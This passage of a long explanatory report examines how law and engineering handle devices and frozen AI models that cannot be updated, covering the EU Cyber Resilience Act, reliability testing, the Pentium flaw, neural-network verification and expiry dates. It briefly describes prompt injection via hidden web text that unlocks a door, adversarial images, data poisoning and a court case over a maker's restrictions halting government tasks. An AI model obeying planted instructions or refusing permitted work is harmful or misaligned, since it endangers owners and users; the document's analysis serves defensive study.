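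The Act excludes several kinds of products, including medical devices, cars, certified aircraft equipment and marine equipment, because other EU rules cover their security. The five-year minimum would therefore not have applied to the Medtronic pumps and Abbott pacemakers. The rules for medical devices do require makers to manage security risks, and those for cars cover software updates throughout a vehicle's life. The Act covers fitness trackers that are not medical devices, and many small leisure drones.

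Products that a company develops or modifies exclusively for defence or national security are exempt too. The Act covers a camera drone that a company sells to both farmers and an army, but not a version that the company builds only for the army, with a model that steers towards a target after the radio link fails. The preamble encourages governments to protect exempt products at least as well as the Act would, but an army that wants ten years of updates has to require them in the contract.

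The Act covers only products sold in the EU, and many of the devices that Mirai infected were elsewhere. Makers that sell one design worldwide may give all their customers the same updates, but the Act does not require them to.

### Rules in Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom has regulated connected consumer products since April 2024. Makers may not give every unit the same default password, which is the weakness that Mirai used. They must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum time they will provide security updates. This helps shoppers compare routers, but the update rule is weaker than the EU's because it does not require any particular length, so a maker can offer a very short period.

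In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new medical devices since March 2023. A company that seeks approval for a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. It must be able to release patches, on a regular schedule for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones, and it must list the device's software components. The law does not specify how many years the company must keep providing patches. It also does not apply to most devices approved earlier, so a hospital can keep using an old infusion pump that would not meet its requirements.

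In February 2026, CISA ordered US civilian federal agencies to find the routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of their networks that no longer receive support, and to remove them over the following 12 to 18 months. Unlike the EU Act, the order places the duty on the owner, so it can remove flaws that no maker will ever repair. But it does not bind households, private companies or town waterworks, and the agencies have to pay for the replacements.

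### Who pays for the harm?

New EU product liability rules will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury or certain other damage from a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product. They do not require updates, but a maker can be liable for a defect caused by a missing update, according to the European Commission's FAQs. The rules also make the maker liable for a defect that an update introduces.

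These rules cover some products that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out, such as pacemakers and cars, but they would do little for most victims of an abandoned router. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose website went down in a botnet attack could not. Most claims also expire ten years after the product reached the market, so a worker injured in 2045 by the controller sold in 2028 would normally be too late to claim.

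Courts have yet to decide how the liability rules treat a product that could never accept updates. A maker that can still send updates keeps some control over its product, which weakens the defence that the defect appeared only after the sale. The maker of a permanently fixed product could argue that it lost control at the sale. An injured customer could reply that the product was defective because it could not be updated. The customer's argument seems stronger where the maker could have foreseen the need for changes.

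### Is a model's mistake a vulnerability?

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition does not mention code, so it can include a weakness in a model. But it covers only weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit, and many of a model's mistakes happen without any attacker. The last column of the table below gives an interpretation of how the definition applies to four cases, since no court has ruled on any of them.

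| What goes wrong | Who exploits it | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| A vibration sensor misses faults after the owner installs a different motor | Nobody | Not a vulnerability |
| A specially altered picture gets past a phone's image filter | The sender | A vulnerability |
| Hidden text on a web page makes a home assistant unlock the door | The page's author | A vulnerability, which the maker must report if attackers use it |
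| The owner of a talking toy persuades it to give dangerous instructions | The owner | Unclear |

The text most clearly supports counting the altered picture as a vulnerability. One recital describes "data poisoning or adversarial attacks" as exploiting vulnerabilities specific to AI. Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data, and adversarial attacks use inputs like the altered picture. The recital deals with AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, but it would be odd if the same weakness did not count as a vulnerability in a less important product.

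If an owner tricks their own toy, the maker would probably not have to report the flaw, because the duty to report covers flaws that a malicious person exploits without the permission of the system's owner. The maker might still have to deal with the flaw if a stranger could exploit it over the network.

The Act also forbids selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, but it counts a flaw as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions, and it applies the rule on the basis of the maker's risk assessment. Without these limits, the rule might ban any product that contains a neural network if every trained model is vulnerable to some attack, as Spring and colleagues believed. With them, a maker could sell an image filter that fails only in a laboratory, but would have more trouble defending one that anybody could fool with a published tool.

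### Are weights software?

The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explained that computer code generally means either the instructions a processor carries out or the text programmers write. A file of weights is neither, because it contains only numbers that other software uses in its calculations.

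This hardly matters for a model inside a device, because the Act covers the whole product. The maker of a security camera must deal with a vulnerability whether it is in the firmware, the weights or a chip's wiring. A company that puts a hardwired model into a product must be ready to handle attacks on the model for the entire support period. It could add an outside filter or an adapter, or switch off the affected function. If none of these reduced the risk enough, it might have to recall the product. Other rules would apply to the medical-diagnosis chip that Li proposed, but a home robot with the same kind of chip would fall under the Act.

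The chip would also be a product in its own right if its maker sold it separately. A chip company that expected customers to replace the model every year might argue for a one-year support period. That argument would be reasonable for a card in a data-centre server, which a technician can swap, but weak for a chip sealed inside a robot that a family keeps for eight years.

The definition matters more for weights that people download on their own. If a file of weights is not software, the developer of an open-weight model may have no duties under the Act. A download usually includes some code to run the model, which might bring the package within the definition. Even then, the Act does not cover free and open-source software that its developer does not make money from. A model supplied for free may still be covered, because a company may earn money from it indirectly.

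A company that builds a downloaded model into its own product has clearer duties. It must check the model before using it and deal with vulnerabilities in it afterwards, even if the developer has no duties or has shut down. Models that people use only as an online service generally fall outside the Act, unless a product needs the service to perform one of its functions.

### When does retraining create a new product?

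If a maker substantially modifies a product, it may have to assess the product again as if it were new. A security update normally doesn't count as a substantial modification if it lowers the risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged. The preamble says these updates usually involve only minor changes to the source code. Retraining a model may change every weight and leave the source code untouched, so that description does not help much in deciding whether retraining is a substantial modification.

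The legal test concerns the effect of a change, not its size. According to Addleshaw Goddard, even a security update can be a substantial modification under the July guidance if it creates new or greater security risks that the maker did not foresee. For example, retraining a door camera to recognise faces in poor light would probably count if a printed photograph could then open the door, but probably not if the new model were as hard to fool as the old one. By the same logic, a small adapter could be a substantial modification, while a complete set of new weights might not be.

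The maker has to find out which is the case before it releases the update. Firmware engineers can often show that a change did not touch most of the product, and Orrick reports that makers need not repeat tests for unaffected parts. This helps less with a neural network, because the negative flips that Sheng and Lu found show that a maker cannot assume the rest of the model is unchanged.

A maker can reduce the uncertainty by describing future retraining in its original risk assessment, because it matters under the guidance whether the maker foresaw the new risks. The maker could state what data it will use, which attacks it will test and what results would stop a release. This reading fits the text, but the Commission has not confirmed it for neural networks.

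A customer who retrains the model may take on the maker's duties. If a shop substantially modifies the model in a security camera and then resells the camera, the shop counts as a manufacturer. It is responsible only for the part it changed if the security of the whole product is unaffected, but otherwise it may be responsible for the whole product. A substantial modification does not automatically restart the support period, though the maker has to reconsider whether the period is still long enough.

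### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a separate law from 2024, covers some of the mistakes that involve no attacker. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or help to keep machinery safe, to be accurate, robust and secure. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk product that meets that law's security requirements also satisfies the AI Act's where the two overlap, but it must still meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

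A model that loses accuracy as conditions change therefore falls mainly under the AI Act. Its provider, the company that supplies the system under its own name, must monitor performance for as long as the system is in use. If the system no longer meets the requirements, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The AI Act sets no minimum support period like the five years in the Cyber Resilience Act. It also has few requirements for models that are not high-risk, so the sensor with the new motor may fall under neither law if it only saves its owner money on repairs.

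The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. Amendments that lawmakers agreed on in 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A machine sold in early 2028 may therefore have to meet the security rules about eight months before the accuracy rules apply to its model. Systems already on the market will mostly stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which again gives a company a reason not to change an old model.

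The AI Act is clearer than the Cyber Resilience Act about planned changes. If a system continues to learn after its sale, changes that the provider defined in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This rule may not cover a frozen model that the provider replaces once a year, since such a model does not learn between replacements. Orrick notes that the Commission may issue further guidance on how the two laws interact. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence.

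### Approving a model's changes in advance

Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve changes to a medical device in advance, including changes to a model that the maker has not yet trained. The FDA does this by accepting a predetermined change control plan as part of the device's approval. The plan describes the maker's intended changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If a later change follows the plan, the maker can release it without a new application.

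For example, a company might sell a model that finds lung tumours in images from two types of scanner, with a plan that allows it to retrain the model for a third type. The plan might require the new model to find at least 95% of the tumours in a set of test images and to do no worse than the old model on the first two scanners. The second requirement would guard against new errors on images that the old model read correctly. If the new model found 96% of the tumours but missed more than the old model did on one of the first two scanners, the company could not release it under the plan.

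These plans address the approval delay that held back Abbott's improved defibrillator software. They also let doctors and the FDA know in advance how far a model may change. But a plan permits updates without requiring them, so a company can leave an approved plan unused if retraining costs too much.

A plan covers only specific changes that the maker could describe at the start, and the device must keep the same intended use. If the lung model failed for patients with a rare implant, the correction might fall outside the plan and need a separate review. The FDA can approve a plan for new weights years ahead, but hospitals benefit only if their machines can store and run the new weights.

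## How much must be shown before release if nothing can be fixed later?

A maker that cannot repair its product in the field needs more evidence before the sale than one that can, because it cannot fix problems that the tests missed and early failures reveal. How much more it needs depends on how much harm later repairs would have prevented.

### What a correction is worth

Suppose a fleet of devices runs for a total of 10 million hours a year for five years, and all the devices share a flaw that causes one failure per million hours on average. That makes ten failures a year, or 50 over the five years if nobody fixes the flaw.

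If the first failure reveals the flaw and a fix reaches every device half a year later, the fleet has about six failures instead of 50. The first comes after 0.1 year on average, and about five more follow while the maker prepares and distributes the fix. A fleet that nobody could correct would need a failure rate about eight times lower, 0.12 per million hours, to do as little harm.

The benefit shrinks if the fix takes longer or if people don't recognise failures as signs of a flaw. The table gives the expected number of failures over five years.

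| Time from noticing the flaw to repairing every device | Each failure has a 100% chance of revealing the flaw | 10% chance | 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2 | 11 | 32 |
| Half a year | 6 | 15 | 35 |
| Two years | 21 | 30 | 43 |
| No repair | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Cutting the delay from two years to one month prevents 19 failures when every failure reveals the flaw, but about half as many when only one failure in 50 does. Frozen models probably belong towards the right of the table, because their wrong answers usually look like their right ones. Their makers might gain more from better monitoring than from faster updates.

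A fix also has to reach the devices. If it reached only a quarter of them, as Abbott's firmware had after two years, the fleet would have 39 failures instead of six. The fix must also work, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad one could make the product less reliable by any amount.

### How many hours without failure are enough?

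If a device fails at a constant rate of r per hour, its chance of running for n hours without failing is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn equals 3. After n hours of testing without a failure, a tester can therefore argue that the rate is probably below 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

To support a claim of less than one failure per million hours, the maker needs about three million hours of testing without a failure. A thousand devices running day and night would accumulate those hours in just over four months. Showing the lower rate of 0.12 per million hours, which the uncorrectable fleet needs, would take them nearly three years. A single failure during the test raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the total hours tested, so supporting the same claim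 takes over 50% more testing.

Even a test without failures leaves a lot of doubt about a much longer period of use. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for someone who starts with no knowledge of the product, t hours without failure give even odds of another t. More generally, the chance of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s). After three million hours without failure, the fleet has a 3/53 chance, or about 6%, of completing its 50 million hours without one.

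These calculations assume that the failure rate is constant, that testers notice every failure, and that the product on sale is identical to the one they tested. They also assume that each kind of input is as common in the test as in use. For a model that reads scans, counting scans makes more sense than counting hours. Supporting a claim of fewer than one error in 100,000 scans takes about 300,000 scans without an error, and somebody has to know the right answer for each.

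The bound does not cover conditions that were absent from the test. If none of the scans came from a patient with a certain implant, a million more scans like them would reveal nothing about that implant. Distribution shift can introduce such conditions after the sale.

It does not cover attackers either, because they choose their inputs. Suppose an image filter fails on one picture in a trillion. A test with a billion random pictures would almost certainly find no failure. But an attacker who found one of the failing pictures could keep sending it, and the filter would fail every time.

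### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Some products must be so reliable that no practical test could confirm that they are. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, discusses aircraft controls. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight has to be one in a billion, the system may fail only once in about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce a single failure, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

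A target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is less extreme than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a system meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

Finding and fixing faults during testing helps less and less as a program improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and leave the rare ones behind. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly 12 times as much testing improved the reliability of a command-and-control program less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental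 programs and found that exposing the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Tests can run much faster than real use if a system receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month, which testers could check in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the aircraft target. A model that reads a few scans an hour could benefit in the same way, and a hardwired chip such as HC1 could answer test questions very quickly. But testers also have to judge the answers, which often takes longer than producing them and might require a doctor if the answers are medical advice.

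Another possible shortcut is to combine two separately developed programs. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But experiments have found that separately written programs often fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. Two neural networks trained on similar data could have the same problem.

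A maker might also rely on its record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other knowledge should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten earlier models never needed correction, the next one would still have about an 8% chance of needing it. That estimate is optimistic if the next model differs much from the earlier ones.

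Some products turn out to be extremely reliable, but people usually find out only after many copies have run for a long time, which is too late to correct an unpatchable product. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common suggestion to build a function in hardware instead of software. A complicated function can contain design mistakes in either form, although working in hardware may encourage designers to keep things simple. A year after their article, a mistake in Intel's new processor became the best-known example of a design mistake in hardware.

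### The Pentium division flaw

Intel released the Pentium in 1993 with a faster way to divide numbers. The method worked like long division, but took each digit of the answer from a table of 2,048 entries in the chip's circuits. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. Shirriff (2024) explains in *Intel's $475 million error* that the chip reached these entries in only about one in nine billion random divisions. The error was usually in the ninth or tenth digit, though in rare cases it affected the fourth.

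Intel blamed a script that had left out some entries when it copied the table into the design. Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. Their pattern matched a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end. If Shirriff is right, a proof that every entry met the requirements of the division method would have revealed the flaw, but checking that the factory had copied the table correctly would not have.

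By the 3/n rule, testers would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Intel's testers did find the flaw in May 1994, but the company considered it trivial and quietly corrected the design of later chips. In October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed wrong results in his research and told other people.

Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. It estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which also sold a competing processor, suggested errors could occur every few days. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping computers with Pentiums. A week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, which cost it $475 million.

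Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel about the risk and knows of only one person, Nicely, who noticed the flaw in ordinary use, so the harm was probably small compared with the cost. But anyone who knew the right pair of numbers could produce the error every time, and Intel's average meant little to a customer who had just seen a wrong answer. A maker of hardwired models could face the same reaction if one prompt reliably produced a shocking answer from every unit.

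### What Intel changed afterwards

A processor carries out complicated instructions by following microcode, a series of simpler internal steps. In the Pentium, the microcode was in read-only memory, so Intel could not correct it after manufacture. The Pentium Pro of 1995 also had a small rewritable memory with room for 60 of these steps. Intel had added it to help test the chip, but realised after the division flaw that it could also use the memory for repairs.

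*An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) describes how such repairs work in modern processors. The computer loads the correction when it starts, and the chip stores the address of the faulty step. When the processor reaches that address, it follows the corrected steps from the rewritable memory. The correction disappears when the processor resets, so the computer must reload it each time (*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*, 2019). Intel has since used microcode updates for problems including the Spectre security flaw.

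Intel also began to focus on formal verification of arithmetic after the division flaw, according to Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), who work there. Formal verification proves mathematically, before manufacture, that a design meets its specification for every possible input. One method replaces the numbers in a simulation with symbols that can represent any value, so a single run covers many cases.

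Testing could never cover every possible input to a processor. A single instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible pairs of inputs. Simulating a chip before it is built is also very slow. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that all the simulation of the Core i7 processor on a large group of servers added up to no more than a few minutes of running time on one finished chip.

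Intel relied mainly on formal verification to check the part of that processor that performs the calculations for more than 2,700 kinds of internal step. The work took about 20 person-years. Three mistakes still reached the first chips, the fewest for any major part of the design, and Intel had to correct them before the chips were ready for sale. One got through because the specification was incomplete, another was in circuits the team had not yet verified, and the third occurred because the circuit correctly followed a specified procedure that was wrong.

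A proof can therefore show that a design matches its specification, but not that the specification is right. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and may miss something in the real world.

### What can engineers prove about neural networks?

A neural network is a fixed calculation, so engineers can in principle prove things about it too. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines the task as proving that the output has a certain property for every input in a given set. Researchers most often study local robustness. An image classifier is locally robust around a chosen picture if changing each pixel by up to a small fixed amount never changes its answer.

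Most verification tools calculate limits on what the network can output. For example, a network might take two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1, calculate x + y and x − y, and add the results. The total is 2x, so it must be between −2 and 2. A simple tool that tracks only ranges calculates that each intermediate result is between −2 and 2, so it gives the total a range of −4 to 4. That range is correct but may be too wide to prove anything. Better tools record how each result depends on the inputs, which gives the exact range in this case.

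If the limits are still too loose, the tool can divide the problem into cases. Many artificial neurons output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive, so the tool can examine these two possibilities separately. Each division can double the number of cases, so at worst the work grows exponentially with the size of the network. This is why tools often run out of time.

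Researchers compare their tools for verifying neural networks in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's networks, four of which appear below.

| Network | Number of weights | Inputs that can vary | What the tool tries to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | The controller is stable across a range of conditions |
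| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice meets set rules across a range of flight conditions |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to a picture do not alter the answer |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to about 150,000 | Changes to one, some or all of the values that make up a picture do not alter the answer |

The best of the 13 tools solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main category, or 94%. It proved that the property held in 1,982 of these and found an input that broke it in the other 1,182. The success rate does not predict results for real products, because the organisers limit the total running time and researchers choose which problems to submit. The researchers made some sets harder by leaving out easy cases, and others easier by shrinking the networks.

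AI has made the tools faster to develop. Two people built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked the required evidence, so a maker should not rely on an unchecked result from a single tool. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

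*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. The competition grew to 24 sets in 2026, but its largest network, VGG-16, dates from the 2022 competition, and its small transformers date from 2023. Llama 3.1 8B, the transformer in HC1, has more than 100,000 times as many weights as those small transformers.

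Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two graphics processors, which cut peak memory use by 34% to 39% on some networks without changing the results. But in the most thorough searches, most of the memory held extra numbers that the verification tool stores for each neuron, and splitting the weights does not reduce those.

Even a successful proof may cover little of what a buyer cares about. A proof of local robustness covers small changes to one picture. It does not show that the network was right about other pictures, or that it can recognise a tumour. Developers can train a network to make such proofs easier, but it may become less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly, but its developers could prove that the answer was right and would stay right under tiny changes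 for only 66.0% of the set. A version trained to withstand changes four times as large classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

The most useful proofs are about small controllers with few inputs, because those proofs can cover a whole range of operating conditions. But the drone proof relies on a second neural network that only approximates how a drone moves, so the proof may not apply if a real drone behaves differently in strong wind.

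Language models are much harder to prove safe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a tool that can only observe the model's answers would have to try every prompt in the worst case. A proof becomes practical only if the allowed prompts follow a strict structure, such as a short list of commands for a household appliance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes limiting the probability of rare unsafe answers instead of proving that there are none. Such a limit may be useful for ordinary customers, but it offers less reassurance about an attacker who searches for those rare answers.

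Proofs about ordinary software and circuits are becoming easier to produce. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that language models are well suited to suggesting proofs, since a separate program can reject any that are wrong. A chip company could use such methods to prove that a hardwired chip multiplies by exactly the intended weights. That would rule out a mistake like the Pentium's division error, but the weights themselves could still produce dangerous advice. Dangerous advice is harder to rule out than a wrong division, which can be checked against the one correct answer, because nobody has written a complete specification of safe medical advice.

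Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that nobody has to depend on the software being almost perfect. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. A plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate protection. The maker of a permanent AI model could likewise ensure that a wrong answer from the model cannot cause serious harm by itself.

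## What can protect a device or model that cannot be updated?

In 2014 the security specialist Dan Geer described a dilemma for designers of embedded devices. If the maker cannot manage a device remotely, someone must visit every unit to fix a flaw discovered late, which Geer thought would usually be infeasible because there are too many units, some are impossible to find, and others are in places nobody can reach again. If the maker can manage it remotely, a skilled attacker will concentrate on the remote management channel, then use it to keep control of the device and stay hidden.

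Geer wanted unreachable devices to be certain to stop working by a fixed time, and reachable ones to be able to refuse a command. He repeated the proposal in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (Geer, 2014) at the Black Hat security conference in August 2014.

Attackers can still get into a device that has no remote management. Geer pointed to research in which carefully chosen input made a system perform computations its designers never intended. An attacker may therefore be able to take over a device that its maker cannot repair. Similarly, an attacker can fool a frozen model with an altered picture.

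### When the update channel does the damage

In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled most of the active modems in Ukraine that used the KA-SAT satellite internet network, and many others elsewhere in Europe. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview*, the attackers entered through a badly configured remote-access appliance and reached the part of the network used to manage the modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, which overwrote essential data in the modems' memory and left them unable to connect. Because of the outage, the German operator Enercon lost remote control of a fifth of its wind turbines, according to Aerospace America.

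Firmware updates can do similar damage. In December 2025, intruders attacking Polish wind and solar farms uploaded corrupted firmware to Hitachi controllers, according to OMICRON's *Escalation of Cyber Sabotage*.

A maker can also disable its own products by mistake. In August 2017 the American company LockState sent some of its internet-connected door locks firmware meant for a different model. The error affected about 500 customers, whose locks could no longer connect to the company's servers. LockState therefore could not send a correction, and customers had to return part of the lock or wait for a new one.

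A device can refuse some of these commands. It can check for and reject firmware meant for another device model, as in Moran's design. It can also keep a spare copy of its firmware where remote commands cannot overwrite it, or require somebody to press a button before a dangerous change, though that would be inconvenient on a remote pump.

Makers often send an update to a few devices first to catch mistakes. An attacker who controls the management system would skip this step, so a delay has to be built into the devices. For example, if each device waited a random time of up to a week before installing anything, only about a seventh of them would install a malicious update on the first day, but urgent fixes would be just as slow.

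Even a perfect signature check does not protect against an update that the maker itself signed. Geer wondered how long it would be before a US surveillance court ordered a special update for one person's phone to collect evidence. If phones accepted only software listed in a public log, an update made for one person would have to be listed there, where anyone could see it.

### The maker as a security risk

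In September 2026 a US appeals court accepted that a maker's influence over an AI model can be a security risk even if the maker means well. The case was about Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 law. One official's reasons included Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

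Anthropic said in a court filing that it could neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). At a hearing in a parallel case in California, the government's lawyer did not dispute a similar statement but argued that Anthropic might manipulate future updates, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

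In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department by two votes to one. Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk includes the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or maintenance so as to deny or disrupt its function. The majority held that the person's motive does not matter. It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority responded to Anthropic's lack of control over delivered models by saying that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

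The majority therefore did not accept a frozen model as a solution for the department. Rejecting one is reasonable for a customer who needs the latest capabilities, but less reasonable for the owner of a pump controller, who may be happy with the same software for 20 years. Freezing a model also preserves whatever its maker trained into it, including any restrictions the customer dislikes.

A customer can refuse unwanted changes by testing each new version and keeping the old one if the new one fails. Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Testing works well for changes that show up in ordinary tasks, but it could miss a restriction that applies only in a rare situation.

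The ruling is weak evidence about how often makers abuse their influence. The judges decided whether the department's fear was reasonable, not whether Anthropic had ever tampered with a deployed model, and they gave the department extra deference on national security. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, makes a similar criticism. In August, a federal judge in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

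Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority was also troubled by the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. An expiry date like the one Geer proposed would make a shutdown certain, but the owner could at least know when to expect it.

### What an expiry date would do

An expiry date limits how long a flawed device stays in use. Suppose a device lasts ten years and a flaw is equally likely to become known at any time in that period. On average, the device then runs for five years with a known flaw. If it expired after five years, the average for flaws found in that time would fall to two and a half years, but the owner would have to buy twice as many devices.

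Something close to Geer's proposal happened by accident in March 2025. Google's second-generation Chromecast, a small device that plays video from a phone on a television, and its Chromecast Audio stopped working for people around the world. A certificate that let apps recognise the devices as genuine had expired after ten years. Google released a fix within days, but some owners had already reset their devices to factory settings to try to fix them, which made recovery harder.

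The Chromecasts recovered because Google could still reach them. If the same certificate had expired in an unreachable device, the owner would have had to throw it away. An expiry date may also stop the wrong part of a device. The Chromecasts could no longer play video from most apps, but they were still on their owners' home networks, where an attacker might have been able to use them. To protect other people, an expired router would have to disconnect from the network, not just stop serving its owner.

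A device also needs a reliable way to measure time. If it uses a clock, an attacker might set the clock back to keep it running or forward to disable it early. A battery that runs down and cannot be recharged is harder to manipulate.

A pacemaker's battery already limits the device's life to about a decade, and the device warns doctors months ahead so they can plan a replacement. A software expiry date that stopped pacing would be far more dangerous than most of the flaws it guarded against, since a patient who depended on the pacemaker could die. A safer design would switch off the long-range radio on the expiry date and keep pacing the heart. The patient would lose home monitoring, but a clinic could still communicate with the implant through a device held against the skin.

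An international agreement already requires one kind of weapon to expire. Under a 1996 protocol, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or fired by artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup mechanism, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

An army would find a fixed expiry date harder to accept for a drone with a frozen targeting model, because drones may spend years in storage and an enemy who learned the date could wait for it. The army could make the targeting model work only if soldiers had renewed its authorisation within the past few days. This would disable lost and stolen drones, but it would not help if the model chose the wrong target an hour after take-off.

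An expiry date does little about early failures. The hospital models that Kopanitsa studied became noticeably worse calibrated within six months, so a ten-year limit would come much too late. A date for mandatory retesting would be more useful. The hospital would compare the model's recent predictions with what happened to patients, and the model would stop issuing warnings if nobody recorded a satisfactory result. The chip would need a small amount of rewritable memory to store the new date, even if all the model's weights were permanent.

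Expiry dates also give makers a way to sell more devices. In a discussion of an earlier version of Geer's argument in LWN's *Geer* (2013), one reader complained that endless updates were good only for enforcing planned obsolescence and remote control. Expiry dates invite the same suspicion, particularly if the company that chooses the date also sells the replacement. Buyers could at least compare products if makers had to state the date before the sale.

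### Isolation and filters

Disconnecting a device from outside networks is often the quickest way to protect it. Abiomed's customers disconnected their heart-pump controllers, and doing the same would have stopped most of the recent attacks on water controllers.

But isolation is hard to maintain, because a separate network still has to connect to something. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes the Polish attack of 29 December 2025, which also hit a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Investigators later found that the attackers had reached a second heat and power plant from a wind farm through a private APN, a closed part of a mobile phone network that connects a customer's equipment without using the public internet (CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*). Investigators had not seen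 this route before and needed more than three months to work out what had happened, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

Anyone who relies on a closed network therefore has to trust everything else connected to it. The wind farm could endanger the heating plant without controlling it. A filter between the two sites that allowed only the few kinds of message each one needed would have limited what the attackers could do.

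Attackers cannot replace a model's weights over a network if the model runs on an isolated machine. But many harmful inputs reach a model through its normal work. A person wearing the T-shirt that fools image detectors can fool an isolated detector by walking past its camera. Isolation also keeps the model's maker from seeing its mistakes.

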